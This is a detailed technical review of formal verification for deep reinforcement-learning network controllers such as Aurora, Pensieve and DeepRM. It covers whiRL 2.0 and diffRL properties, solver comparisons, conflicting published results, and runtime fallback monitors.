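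Aurora has no useful division of this kind, because every state is an initial state. The "invariants" that whiRL 2.0 computes for Aurora are simpler. They are limits within which a single decision is always right, or is never wrong by more than a certain amount.

A counterexample remains valid when the range widens, so there is a single threshold beyond which the property fails. The tool can find this threshold by binary search.

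Algorithm 1 finds a limit on how sharply Aurora can cut its rate in excellent conditions. The user chooses a slack ε and a precision η. Conditions count as excellent when all latency gradients lie between −ε and ε, all latency ratios lie between 1 and 1 + ε, and all sending ratios equal 1. The algorithm searches for a value b such that the network's output is always above b but can be at or below b + η.

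Suppose the lowest output in these conditions is −2.3, the search starts with the interval from −8 to 0, and η is 1:

| Query: can the output be at or below … | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | UNSAT | −4 to 0 |
| −2 | SAT | −4 to −2 |
| −3 | UNSAT | −3 to −2 |
| −2.5 | UNSAT | −2.5 to −2 |

The algorithm returns −2.5. Aurora's formula divides the sending rate by 1.0625 for an output of −2.5, so no single decision can cut the rate by more than about 6 per cent. Ten such cuts would still reduce it by 45 per cent, so a limit on one decision is useful mainly when combined with a limit on the number of consecutive cuts. Amir and colleagues report that the search takes a few seconds, but they don't report the limit it found for Aurora.

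Algorithm 2 deals with heavy packet loss. The user sets an upper limit P on the sending ratio, and the algorithm searches for a lower limit L such that Aurora always cuts its rate when all ten ratios lie between L and P. Suppose P is 9 and the lowest L that works is 4.2. The algorithm tries 5 (UNSAT), 3 (SAT) and 4 (SAT), then stops because the remaining search range is no wider than 1. It returns 5, so Aurora always cuts its rate when between 80 and 89 per cent of packets are lost in every interval.

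A precision of 1 is coarse because loss rises from zero to half of all packets as the ratio goes from 1 to 2. The published pseudocode also never runs a query at P. If every query returns SAT, it returns P as a safe limit without checking it, a flaw that one more query would fix.

### What whiRL 2.0 proved

Amir and colleagues ran the experiments on a desktop computer with six processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory.

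| Controller | Result | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions | k-induction, k = 2 | a few seconds |
| Aurora | eventually cuts its rate under heavy loss | k-induction, k = 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | does not pick the highest bitrate on a poor connection | k-induction, k = 1 | about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | scores the second job above waiting when identical jobs fill the queue | abstraction | a few seconds |

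The k = 2 proof means that, as long as conditions stay excellent, at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises Aurora's rate. The tool starts at k = 1, so it presumably found that a single decision can fail to raise the rate.

This guarantee doesn't limit the size of the changes, so Aurora could satisfy it while its rate fell towards the minimum, for example by alternately cutting the rate by 2.5 per cent and raising it by 0.1 per cent. This can't happen if the ten intervals in the history are identical and the next one is the same again. The state then stays the same, so Aurora would repeat any decision not to speed up, and the proof rules out two such decisions in a row.

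The proof for heavy loss shows that at least one of any five consecutive decisions must cut the rate, a question whiRL 1.0 had left open when it timed out at k = 9. The five copies of the network contain 240 ReLUs. The longest loop search that whiRL 1.0 completed had 384, but it covered only histories that repeat, a restriction the new proof does not need. Up to four decisions may still pass without a cut, at least in the model, which does not calculate how the sending rate affects loss.

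For Pensieve, the assumptions determine how much the proof covers. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems*, a longer version of the same paper, give these:

- Each chunk contains four seconds of video.
- Chunks take between 4 and 15 seconds to download, in steps of 0.1 seconds, with the download time fixed in each query.
- The number of chunks left can take any value.
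- A violation means choosing HD, the highest of the six bitrates.

whiRL 1.0 had looked for runs of up to eight decisions in which every choice was above SD, the lowest bitrate. The new property allows any choice except HD, so it permits five of the six bitrates. But it applies to every decision separately, and to videos of any length. Neither result implies the other.

Ruling out only HD makes sense because a slow download does not always require a switch to SD. Suppose the last chunks were in HD, and each contained 17.2 megabits and took five seconds to download. The connection then delivered 3.4 megabits per second, which is far more than SD needs but too little for HD. A connection that takes more than four seconds to deliver a chunk cannot sustain HD, whatever the chunk's bitrate.

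The proof does not cover download times between the steps, such as 4.05 seconds, or those above 15 seconds. The later finding that Pensieve picked HD on a connection of 0.001 megabits per second does not contradict it, because downloads at that speed take far longer than 15 seconds. Since k is 1, the proof concerns one decision at a time, like the 2019 checks. It still covers long videos because Pensieve does not pick HD in any state that meets the assumptions, so the order of the states does not matter.

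For DeepRM, the researchers let resource use range from empty to full. They proved that when the queue's five places hold identical jobs, the network always scores the second job above waiting, so waiting is never its highest-scoring action. The network therefore never waits while five small jobs would fit, but it also never waits when the cluster is full. Amir and colleagues conclude that the earlier counterexamples on a full cluster were the general case, not rare exceptions.

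They interpret this as a bias towards the second job, caused by a suboptimal policy. The proof shows slightly less than that, because another job could score even higher. Whether the policy is suboptimal is also debatable, since DeepRM's simulator treats a request for a job that cannot fit as a decision to wait. The proof also doesn't cover a queue of mixed jobs, where such requests could do more harm.

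### Equal rewards, different behaviour

Amir and colleagues used Algorithm 2 to compare their retrained Auroras, which had learned from the same data and earned similar rewards but failed under different patterns of heavy loss.

Some failed to cut their rate only when the highest sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. They would cut it if the ratios were between 3 and 5 (losses of 67 to 80 per cent), but might not if the ratios ranged from 2 to 5.

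In other networks, the absolute level of the sending ratios mattered. Such a network always cut its rate when all the ratios lay between 1 and some value M, but did not always do so when the range extended slightly beyond M. If M were 6, the network would react correctly to losses of up to 83 per cent, however much they fluctuated, but could fail at higher losses.

Average reward could not show the difference between these networks, because sending ratios this high were rare in training. An operator who expects sudden swings in loss would have reason to prefer the second kind, and could identify one with a few seconds of solver time per network.

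The range from 1 to M in the description of these networks includes histories in which every ratio is exactly 1, meaning that no packets were lost. If the description is taken literally, a network that always cuts its rate in this range also cuts it on an idle link with steady delay. It would then violate the requirement that Aurora eventually speed up, even though its reward matched the original's. Amir and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

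### Why the two Aurora results conflict

No state in the loop that Eliyahu and colleagues reported is good, and each follows from the one before. Any two consecutive states therefore satisfy the k-induction query at k = 2. If the loop has only one state, that state follows itself and serves as both states in the query. whiRL 2.0 should have returned SAT for the same network and property, but Amir and colleagues report UNSAT.

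Amir and colleagues write that they proved the property "as formulated" in the earlier study. Guy Katz and Michael Schapira worked on both papers, and each paper cites the other, yet neither mentions the disagreement. Amir and colleagues write only that whiRL 1.0 could not verify the two liveness properties. This is accurate for the eventual cut under heavy loss, where the tool ran out of time, but for the eventual increase it had returned a counterexample.

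They may have understood the earlier result differently. When they introduce Algorithm 1, they write that previous work had shown Aurora violating the safety property that it should not cut its rate at the next step in excellent conditions. Eliyahu and colleagues did not list this property, though their counterexample implies that it fails. The new proof would be compatible with a single wrong decision but not with a loop of them.

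#### Different ranges

Eliyahu and colleagues allowed latency gradients and ratios to deviate from their ideal values by up to 0.01. In the appendix to the longer version, Amir and colleagues define the properties with a slack ε but do not give its value. If their ε was below 0.01, the earlier counterexample could fall outside the range of their proof.

Whether this could explain the conflict depends on the counterexample. If it was a steady history, the network in the earlier study also slowed down on the perfect history. The perfect history meets the conditions for any ε, so a smaller ε would not have removed the violation. If the counterexample alternated between two sets of readings, a smaller ε might have excluded it.

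#### Different networks

The studies more likely conflict because they verified different networks. Amir and colleagues describe their Aurora as having a single hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. The original design had two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 neurons. Eliyahu and colleagues list a total of 48 for their retrained Aurora but don't describe its layers. If they kept the original layout, their network differed from the one Amir and colleagues describe. Amir and colleagues may also have simply described the same network loosely.

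Two networks with the same layout could give opposite results if they were trained separately. The retrained Auroras differed in this way under heavy loss and, if the description is literal, in excellent conditions too. Aurora networks also differed in the later NN4SysBench results, where one sped up when it should have and a larger one did not.

Eliyahu and colleagues may have retrained their network or revised their results between the release of the code and the presentation of their paper. The code archive *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), which includes the original experiments, appeared on 18 May 2021, three months before they presented the paper.

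#### An error in one of the checks

If the network and the ranges were the same, one of the two results is wrong. The counterexample is much easier to check, since anyone can run the network on it. An UNSAT answer depends on the solver and the encoding of the property, and an extra condition in the query could exclude a real violation. Yang and colleagues later traced one of whiRL's Aurora results to a wrongly encoded property, so a similar mistake is plausible here.

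#### The numbers in the conference talk

Another clue is a table of Aurora's properties in the slides from the October 2021 talk. Amir and colleagues give k = 2 for the eventual increase, which fits both the old violation and the new proof. They list the requirement to cut the rate at the next step under heavy loss as violated, with k = 1. The other two properties are an eventual change of rate in excellent conditions, with k = 1, and an eventual cut under heavy loss, with k = 2. No property in the table has k = 5, the value the paper reports for the eventual cut.

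This argument assumes that each number is the smallest k that gave a definite answer, and that all the numbers refer to the same network and ranges. whiRL's loop search needs at least two states, so a liveness property with k = 1 must have been proved. That property must be the eventual change, so the output is never 0 in excellent conditions. It cannot be the eventual cut, because a proof at k = 1 would mean that the network always cuts its rate under heavy loss, which the table's k = 1 violation contradicts.

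As in the earlier checks, an output that is never 0 must have the same sign for all these histories. If it were positive, k = 1 would also have been enough to prove the eventual increase. The table lists k = 2, so the output must be negative, and the eventual increase fails.

On this reading, the talk agrees with whiRL 1.0 and contradicts the paper it accompanied. But the evidence is indirect, because the table may combine results from both studies.

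#### How to settle the question

The cause of the conflict remains unknown. Both research groups published their code. The most informative test is to run each network once, without a solver, on the perfect history, which is ten intervals with a gradient of 0 and both ratios equal to 1. This takes about 1,500 multiplications for a single layer of 48 neurons.

An output of zero or less from the whiRL 2.0 network would refute the proof, because this history can follow itself. If that output is positive and the whiRL 1.0 network's is negative, the studies verified different networks, and both results can be right. If both outputs are positive, the next step is to run the whiRL 2.0 network on the states of the earlier counterexample. The proof is wrong if the network fails to speed up on two consecutive states within the proof's ranges.

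## 2021 to 2026: checks that compare two decisions of the same controller

A whiRL user has to describe a situation and state what the controller should do in it. The researchers mostly chose extreme situations, such as an idle link or a full cluster, because the right decision there is obvious. But controllers also face many ordinary situations in which nobody knows the right decision. As Zangooei and colleagues note, reinforcement learning has no labelled data that would provide it.

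Comparing two decisions of the same controller can reveal errors even when the user doesn't know which output is right. It is hard to say whether a player with 11 seconds of video in its buffer should pick 1,200 or 1,850 kilobits per second, but if it picks the highest bitrate at 11 seconds, it should not pick the lowest at 11.1. A solver can search for two nearly identical inputs with very different outputs.

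### Comparisons around one known state

In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska (2021) started from a known state of Pensieve and let each input move by up to ε times its full range. They computed the smallest ε that changes the highest-scoring bitrate, to a precision of 0.001. They used the network that Pensieve's designers had trained, which has about 110,000 parameters.

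They did this for two states. In the first, throughput was constant and the buffer was at its average level. The second came from test data, and in it the network gave high probabilities to several bitrates.

| Inputs that can move | Smallest ε, steady state | Smallest ε, uncertain state |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.081 | 0.042 |
| throughputs and download times | 0.200 | 0.062 |
| buffer only | 0.335 | 0.140 |

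In the steady state, measurement errors of up to 8 per cent of each input's range therefore cannot change the decision. The searches in this table took between 16 seconds and about nine minutes.

Dethise and colleagues also let some inputs take any value, as if the measurement had failed. Wrong sizes for the next chunk never changed the decision in either state, but wrong throughputs could change it in both.

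Most of these results concern only two states, but one covers a much larger region. Other researchers had noticed that Pensieve almost never picks 1,200 kilobits per second. Dethise and colleagues proved that this bitrate never has the highest score when the last four throughputs were all 1,200 kilobits per second, whatever the other 21 inputs are. Pensieve still picks it occasionally, because its choices are random.

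In 2023, Huang and colleagues presented UINT, a framework for verifying and interpreting learned network controllers. Yang and colleagues say it was the first to express interpretation questions as SMT problems. One such question is how far the output can move when a chosen input shifts by up to ε. According to Zangooei and colleagues, UINT's robustness checks also start from particular inputs and outputs.

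In *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (2023), Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba dropped the fixed starting state and let the solver choose any two inputs that were close together. They stated properties for Pensieve but checked only CMARS, their own controller, which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. Its network had 19 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 30 possible allocations. The controller violated two of three properties, and in one counterexample a change of 0.0001 in the inputs moved the allocation by 16 units out of 30.

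A check on a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons took 0.87 seconds, but checks on networks with wider layers could take hours. The 2026 framework, diffRL, grew out of this work.

### The diffRL formula

In diffRL, x is a state, s is a small change to it, and π(x) is the action that the controller takes in state x. A property has the form

for all x in X and all s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

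X is the region of states under study, and lᵢ and uᵢ limit the change to input i. The function f measures how much the action changes, and d is the largest acceptable change. Zangooei and colleagues call this a symbolic property because x remains a variable.

They use the formula for two kinds of requirement:

- **Robustness:** a small change in the inputs should not change the action much. Every sᵢ lies between −ε and ε, and f(y, z) = |y − z|.
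- **Monotonicity:** when one input rises, the action should not move in the wrong direction. For an action that should rise with the input, only that input can change, by between 0 and ε, and f(y, z) = y − z, the amount by which the action falls.

The paper prints z − y for this second case, which would instead limit how far the action rises. This appears to be an error in the text, because the paper's Pensieve queries and Aurora formula use the correct direction.

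The formula can also compare two controllers on the same input, for example to find states where a new policy differs sharply from a trusted one.

For Pensieve, Zangooei and colleagues defined three properties. Capacity utilisation means that a rise in measured throughput should not lower the bitrate, and rebuffering avoidance means that a fuller buffer should not lower it either. Robustness covers small changes to any of the inputs.

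### Two copies and a list of forbidden pairs

diffRL places two copies of the network side by side. The first receives x and the second receives x + s. whiRL also joins copies of a network, but there the second copy receives the next state in time. Formally, a diffRL query resembles a two-step whiRL query in which the "transition" is a small disturbance.

Pensieve is difficult to check because it picks the bitrate with the highest score, which is not a linear condition. In 2023, Zangooei and colleagues represented the chosen action with extra integer variables. They could not enter these in Marabou or the CROWN verifier, so they had to use the general-purpose optimiser Gurobi.

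diffRL avoids these variables by listing every pair of actions that would violate the property and running one query per pair. The query for the pair (i, j) searches for an x and an s such that action i has the highest score for x and action j has the highest score for x + s. With six bitrates, this takes five linear inequalities for each copy, which all three of the solvers in the study accept. Apart from ties between scores, the split is exact. The property fails if at least one forbidden pair is possible, and holds if none is.

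Pensieve's two monotonicity properties have the same six forbidden pairs:

| Bitrate for x (kbps) | Forbidden bitrates for x + s (kbps) |
|---|---|
| 1,850 | 300 |
| 2,850 | 300, 750 |
| 4,300 | 300, 750, 1,200 |

Zangooei and colleagues set d to 3 and define a violation as a fall of more than d levels. But the list includes falls of exactly three levels, such as 1,850 to 300, so the checks allowed falls of at most two. Their CMARS checks also used a threshold of "d or more", which matches the number of queries (28 for 15 actions and 105 for 30).

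A small controller shows how such a query works. It has one input x, the measured throughput on a scale from 0 to 1, and two bitrates. The low bitrate always scores 0.5, and the high one scores

h(x) = x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.7).

The controller picks the high bitrate between 0.5 and 0.8, but returns to the low one above 0.8, where the connection is fastest. With ε = 0.01, the only forbidden pair is (high, low). The solver can return x = 0.795 and s = 0.01, since h(0.795) = 0.51 and h(0.805) = 0.49.

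A check around the state x = 0.6 would miss this fault, because h stays above 0.5 from 0.59 to 0.61. A check of the middle half of the range, from 0.25 to 0.75, would also miss it, because the only switch there is from low to high, which is allowed.

### What a tolerance of two levels permits

The Pensieve checks used an ε of 0.01 for every property. A controller that dropped from 4,300 to 1,850 kilobits per second when throughput rose slightly would still pass, because that is a fall of two levels.

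If the checks tolerated no fall at all, a proof for small increases would extend to large ones, because a large increase is a series of small ones. The proof does not extend this way when the checks tolerate a fall of two levels. The bitrate could fall from 4,300 to 1,850 after an increase of 0.01 and to 750 after another 0.01, and neither step would count as a violation. These monotonicity checks therefore detect sudden drops but provide little information about the overall trend.

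The three properties also overlap. The changes that the robustness property allows include raising only the throughput by up to 0.01 and raising only the buffer level. All three properties forbid the same falls, so any violation of a monotonicity property also violates robustness, and a proof of robustness would prove all three.

Robustness has twelve queries because it forbids jumps in both directions. Swapping x and x + s turns a downward jump into an upward one, so six of the queries duplicate the other six except near the edge of the region.

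### Results for Pensieve

Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve, one with hidden layers of 128 neurons and about 103,000 parameters, and one with hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 27,000 parameters. The two versions earned nearly identical rewards during training. Based on the layout in the paper, two copies of the larger version contain 1,792 ReLUs. The researchers checked six stages of training, from the untrained network to 150,000 steps, with a time limit of ten minutes per query.

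They also varied the size of the region X. At 60 per cent coverage, each input can take any value in the middle 60 per cent of its range, and at 100 per cent, any value in the whole range. Most queries got an answer at 60 to 80 per cent, but timeouts became more common as coverage approached 100 per cent.

For capacity utilisation, the larger network had fewer violations later in training than early on, but a few remained at the last checkpoints. Some pairs that the solvers had ruled out became possible again after more training, so later training can undo a property that an earlier version of the network satisfied.

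For the other two properties, Zangooei and colleagues give the number of queries with each outcome. At the last checkpoint, the results for the larger network were:

| Property | Coverage | Pair ruled out | Violation found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rebuffering avoidance | 80% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| rebuffering avoidance | 100% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| robustness | 80% | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| robustness | 100% | 4 | 2 | 6 |

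Zangooei and colleagues describe a "clear dominance of safe outcomes" at lower coverage, especially for rebuffering avoidance. This is true of individual queries, but a property fails if even one possible pair violates it. Both networks therefore fail both properties at 80 per cent coverage. The smaller one has one violation of rebuffering avoidance and two of robustness.

A single jump between two bitrates may have caused all of these violations, one of rebuffering avoidance and two of robustness.

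The smaller network left about 45 per cent fewer queries unresolved for capacity utilisation, which suggests that a designer can make a controller easier to verify without losing reward. But at the last checkpoint and 80 per cent coverage, the smaller network had more timeouts than the larger one on two other checks: three against two for rebuffering avoidance, and eight against four for robustness. Zangooei and colleagues also found that the number of timeouts changed during training, although the size of the network did not, so the difficulty of verification also depends on the shape of the function that the network has learned.

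Some of the counterexamples may be unrealistic, because these checks treat Pensieve's throughputs and download times as independent although they are related. Zangooei and colleagues reply that impossible histories cannot invalidate a proof, and that a user can narrow the ranges to exclude an unrealistic counterexample. But separate ranges cannot express how the inputs are related, so the user would also need to add constraints that link them.

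### Results for Aurora

Aurora outputs one number instead of a score for each action, so its checks need no list of pairs. The network in this study took nine inputs covering three intervals of history and had three layers of 128 neurons. Like whiRL's version, it used ReLUs.

Aurora draws its action from a normal distribution (σ = 0.5) whose mean is the network's output. A violation is a clear change of sign in this mean. Under the monotonicity properties, Aurora should not switch from speeding up to slowing down when a larger share of packets arrives or when delay falls. A violation of either property requires a mean of at least μ = 0.25 for x and at most −0.25 for x + s. The robustness property forbids a switch in either direction after a change of up to 0.01 in any of the inputs.

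Zangooei and colleagues put the chance that the first draw is positive and the second negative at about 40 per cent. Their own formula gives

Φ(μ/σ)² = Φ(0.5)² = 0.691² ≈ 0.48,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The chance is therefore about 48 per cent when the two means are exactly 0.25 and −0.25, and higher when they are further apart. A chance of 40 per cent would correspond to means of about ±0.17. The error does not affect the solver results, because the queries use only the means.

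Random draws often differ in sign even when the mean stays the same. If both means were 0.25, the first draw would be positive and the second negative about 21 per cent of the time. The smallest violation also has a modest effect in practice, since a mean of 0.25 raises the sending rate by only about 0.6 per cent per interval.

The results were the same for all three properties:

| Coverage of each input | Marabou | Gurobi | α,β-CROWN |
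|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | holds | holds | holds |
| 100% | timeout | violated | timeout |

As with Pensieve, the three results are not independent. The robustness property includes the changes that the other two properties allow, so the proof of robustness at 70 per cent also proves the other two.

The proofs cover 70 per cent of the range of each of the nine inputs, and therefore 0.7⁹, or about 4 per cent, of the input space. Every violation that Gurobi found starts in the remaining 96 per cent, with at least one input near the end of its range.

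The effect is stronger for Pensieve. Covering 80 per cent of each input's range covers about 0.4 per cent of the input volume if all 25 inputs vary, or about 1.4 per cent if the six inputs that describe the next chunk are fixed.

Volume does not measure how often a state occurs, because real traffic may spend most of its time in a small part of the input space. But the check on the middle 70 per cent leaves out an important state, the idle link, if the input ranges end at their natural limits. On an idle link, the latency ratio is 1, its lowest possible value, and the share of packets acknowledged is 100 per cent, its highest.

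The proofs also cover only small disturbances. The noise in Jay and colleagues' tests typically shifted the latency ratio by about 0.03. If the network receives this ratio unscaled, that is three times the 0.01 that the robustness check allows.

### Three kinds of solver

The three solvers belong to different families, and the small two-bitrate controller shows how they differ. Suppose we ask whether h(x) = x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.7) can reach 0.8 for some x between 0 and 1.

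Marabou, an SMT-based solver, splits the ReLU into two cases. If the ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0.7 and so is h. If it is active, h = 2.1 − 2x, which is also at most 0.7 because x is at least 0.7. In either case, h cannot reach 0.8. In the diffRL study, Marabou also divided each query into parts that it could solve in parallel.

Gurobi uses mixed-integer programming (MIP), which combines linear constraints with variables that must be whole numbers. It represents the ReLU with an output y, an auxiliary variable r and a switch z that is either 0 or 1:

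y − r = x − 0.7, with y ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0; if z = 1, then r = 0; if z = 0, then y = 0.

At x = 0.8, z = 0 would make r negative, so z must be 1 and y is 0.1. Each neuron that could be either active or inactive needs a switch like z. Zangooei and colleagues first computed the range of every neuron's input, so that neurons with only one possible state did not need a switch.

α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. It computes limits on the output for a whole region at once and divides the region if the limits are too loose. In a simplified version, x lies between 0 and 1 and the ReLU between 0 and 0.3, so h can be at most 1. This does not rule out 0.8. After a split at x = 0.7, the ReLU has only one possible state on each side, and both limits fall to 0.7. Zangooei and colleagues found that dividing the input region worked better for their queries than dividing by the states of neurons. They also extended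 the tool so that it could use the conditions on the output to tighten its limits while splitting the inputs.

No solver was best throughout. In about 60 per cent of the resolved queries on capacity utilisation in the larger Pensieve, one of two solvers found an answer and the other timed out. For the smaller Pensieve, the share was about 35 per cent. Running both solvers therefore resolved many queries that either alone would have left open.

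The Pensieve checks did not use Marabou because it does not support the way this network splits its inputs into groups. This is a limitation of the format, since an ordinary layer with zeros for the missing connections computes the same function. Eliyahu and colleagues had already used Marabou on a modified Pensieve in 2021.

On CMARS, Gurobi was the only solver to answer every query for the two networks with two hidden layers. For one of the two networks with three hidden layers, Marabou found up to 30 per cent more violations than Gurobi. For the other, which has 30 actions, Zangooei and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN terminated on every query but found fewer violations than Marabou. If "terminated" means that it gave a definite answer, the two solvers' answers conflict on at least one query. Running the network on Marabou's counterexample would show which answer is right.

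The comparison also depends on the hardware. α,β-CROWN is designed for massively parallel computation, but Zangooei and colleagues mention only a CPU. α,β-CROWN might have timed out less often on a GPU.

### Are whiRL's properties "point properties"?

Zangooei and colleagues say that whiRL and similar tools can check only "point properties", in which the state and the reference action are fixed constants. This description fits most of the work by Dethise and colleagues, who perturbed two known states, but not their proof about 1,200 kilobits per second, which leaves 21 inputs unbounded.

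The label "local" is too strong for whiRL, because its heavy-loss queries for Aurora set no upper limit on the sending ratio. Eliyahu and colleagues designed whiRL to go beyond earlier verification work, which they criticised for checking only "local" properties, those that cover small changes around a fixed input. The 2023 workshop paper more accurately described whiRL as covering "a constrained subset of the input space".

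The more important difference is what the user must know. With whiRL, the user specifies an undesirable action, such as picking the lowest bitrate, so they must find situations in which that action is clearly wrong. diffRL needs only a rule about how two actions should relate, so it can also cover situations in which the right action is unknown. However, its rules don't check whether either action is good.

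Measuring coverage by volume also undervalues whiRL's choice of queries. The idle-link query fixes ten of Aurora's 30 inputs exactly, so its region has zero volume in the full input space. But many senders will encounter an idle link, and a fault there can waste most of the link's capacity.

### What a single comparison cannot detect

Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a constant output would satisfy their properties and still be useless. They recommend the checks for controllers that already earn good rewards. A controller with a good average reward is unlikely to have a constant output everywhere, but its output could still be constant in one part of the input space.

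Checks that compare two decisions miss the faults that whiRL found. A Pensieve that picks the lowest bitrate throughout a short video never changes its decision, so it violates none of the three properties in those states. An Aurora that slows down on every nearly idle link also passes the monotonicity checks in those states, because they detect a switch from speeding up to slowing down and this sender never speeds up.

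Each diffRL check also covers a single moment. Zangooei and colleagues argue that a proof for a whole region holds however the controller got there. That is correct for requirements about one decision, but comparing two versions of the same moment cannot prove a liveness property, such as that Aurora eventually speeds up.

Some of these comparisons are debatable because the controller's inputs include a history of measurements. In Aurora's delay property, each of the three latency ratios can fall independently. Suppose all three are 1.20, and only the oldest falls to 1.19. Delay is now lower on average, but it appears to be rising, which could be a reason to slow down. Zangooei and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a history of bandwidth measurements and suggest excluding histories with a misleading trend. Their description of the Aurora checks includes no such exclusion, so a violation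 may sometimes be a reasonable response to a trend.

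## 2019 to 2026: what the findings meant for deployment

Kazak et al. and Eliyahu et al. both warned readers to take their counterexamples "with a grain of salt". Some of the systems contain checks that override the network when it makes a bad choice, and the results depend on the training data and the length of training. Eliyahu et al. added that they had verified variants of the three controllers.

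The caveat about variants applies to only some of the findings. In 2019, Kazak and colleagues ran their Pensieve and DeepRM queries on the networks the designers had released, and retrained only Custard. Zangooei and colleagues observe that controllers that choose actions randomly during training usually take their highest-scoring action once deployed. If so, the deterministic 2021 versions of Pensieve and DeepRM are closer to what an operator would run than the random originals.

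The caveat about overrides is harder to assess because neither paper specifies which systems have these checks or what they do. The caveat also applies to the proofs, although the researchers raise it only for their negative results. For example, a rule that caps the sending rate would stop a sender from speeding up on an idle link, regardless of what its network outputs.

Both groups wanted to show that a designer can find out whether a network has had enough training and whether it needs manual safeguards. Neither group claimed that the controllers could never meet the requirements.

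### Verification as an acceptance test

Eliyahu and colleagues propose checking learned controllers against a fixed list of requirements before release, as software teams often do with new versions. The designer specifies the required properties, runs whiRL during training, and accepts the network once it satisfies them all.

Eliyahu and colleagues checked the properties from their own case studies at different stages of training. Aurora trained for seven episodes, and its final network passed the checks on two properties, eventually changing its rate on an idle link and eventually cutting it under heavy loss. Both properties already held after the first episode, while the other two failed at every stage. Pensieve trained for ten episodes, and the one property that passed also did so early, but Eliyahu and colleagues do not report whether the other held at any point.

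This test would never have ended Aurora's training if it had been used as a stopping rule. It is more useful for diagnosing problems. If a property fails at every stage, the designer probably needs to change the reward or the training data, or add an override rule.

Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that heavy penalties explain the early successes of both Aurora and Pensieve. This explanation fits Aurora's response to heavy loss better than its result on an idle link. A network that tended to slow down before training would satisfy both properties that held, and would also fail to speed up on an idle link. Running the test on an untrained Aurora network, as Zangooei and colleagues did with Pensieve, would show how much training contributed.

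A network that passes the test partway through training can fail it after further training, as Zangooei and colleagues' results for Pensieve showed. The designer therefore has to repeat the test on the final network.

### Override rules and new training data

A counterexample can also show where a controller needs an override, and the input condition of the failed query can serve as the trigger. For Aurora, the override might raise the sending rate by 2.5 per cent whenever the last ten intervals had no loss and almost no extra delay. This rule would cover every history that meets the query's input condition, including those the solver did not return.

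Outside that region the network's output is used again, and it may have the same fault. The rule's trigger would also be so narrow that the ordinary noise in Jay and colleagues' tests would often have kept the rule from applying. The designer would need to repeat the query with wider ranges to see how far the fault extends, and then verify the network and the rule together.

Eliyahu and colleagues also suggested adding counterexamples to the training data, but left this to future work. With an image classifier, the designer can add the picture and its correct label. A congestion controller learns from rewards, so the designer has to build a simulated link that produces the history in the counterexample. This is easy for an idle link, which requires only a sender that starts far below capacity and no random loss. It is harder for a specific pattern of heavy, fluctuating loss.

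Zangooei and colleagues likewise propose using counterexamples to guide retraining. In one counterexample, CMARS, the controller for mobile networks, allocated 3 of its 30 units of radio capacity to a group of users, but allocated 29 after a change of 0.001 in the inputs. The network was lightly loaded, with few active devices. Zangooei and colleagues suspect that CMARS's training data contained too few of the situations in which it failed, so a counterexample can show what kind of data to add.

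### Designing a controller that a solver can check

Kazak and colleagues advise designers to avoid inputs that are irrelevant to the decision, such as the shades in DeepRM's picture of the cluster, and inputs that duplicate each other. They prefer continuous inputs to discrete ones and favor piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. Eliyahu and colleagues call this approach "verification-aware design". Zangooei and colleagues' results add a reason to keep networks small.

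A designer could make Pensieve easier to verify by replacing the past download times in its input with past bitrates, while keeping the past throughputs. If a query then fixes every recent chunk at the highest bitrate, "downloaded in less than four seconds" means a throughput above 4.3 Mbps. One query could cover all such histories, whereas Kazak and colleagues needed 160 queries and still left gaps. But bitrates are discrete, so the change follows one piece of advice and goes against another. It might also affect streaming quality, which would need testing.

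For DeepRM, the designer could mark every occupied unit with 1 and every free unit with 0. This would remove the meaningless shades and keep the picture format, which performed better than compact inputs in Mao and colleagues' tests.

Using ReLUs seems to cost little, judging by the rewards of the retrained Auroras, though newer solvers make it less necessary.

### Switching to a simpler rule at run time

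Verification covers only the situations that someone thought to describe, but a monitor can check the controller while it runs. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) built monitors for Pensieve that hand control to a simple rule, Buffer-Based, when Pensieve's decisions no longer seem reliable. Buffer-Based picks a bitrate according to how much video is in the buffer.

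They compared three warning signs:

- **Unfamiliar conditions:** A detector learns what throughput looked like in training. It receives the average and spread of the ten latest throughputs, as calculated at each of the last five steps. Control passes to the simple rule after three unfamiliar results in a row.
- **Disagreement about the action:** Five copies of Pensieve, trained from different random starting points, each give a probability for every bitrate. The monitor measures how far these probabilities diverge.
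- **Disagreement about future reward:** Five networks estimate how much reward Pensieve will earn from its current state, and the monitor measures how far the estimates diverge.

The tests used recorded 3G connections from Norway, recorded 4G connections from Belgium and four sets of artificial conditions. Pensieve beat the simple rule whenever its training and test conditions came from the same set. In the 30 combinations where they came from different sets, it usually did worse than the rule and sometimes worse than picking bitrates at random.

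All three monitors improved Pensieve's worst, average and median scores across the 30 combinations. The detector of unfamiliar conditions gave the highest worst-case and average scores, while the reward estimates produced the highest single score. Disagreement about the action was much less useful, and Pensieve's average score with this monitor was still below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies learn different but equally good policies, and so disagree even in familiar conditions. The monitor then has to be set to intervene only when disagreement is large.

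This protection reduces performance in familiar conditions, where the monitored versions scored between the simple rule and plain Pensieve. The detector trains in less than eight seconds and takes half a millisecond per decision, while each extra copy of Pensieve takes about eight hours to train.

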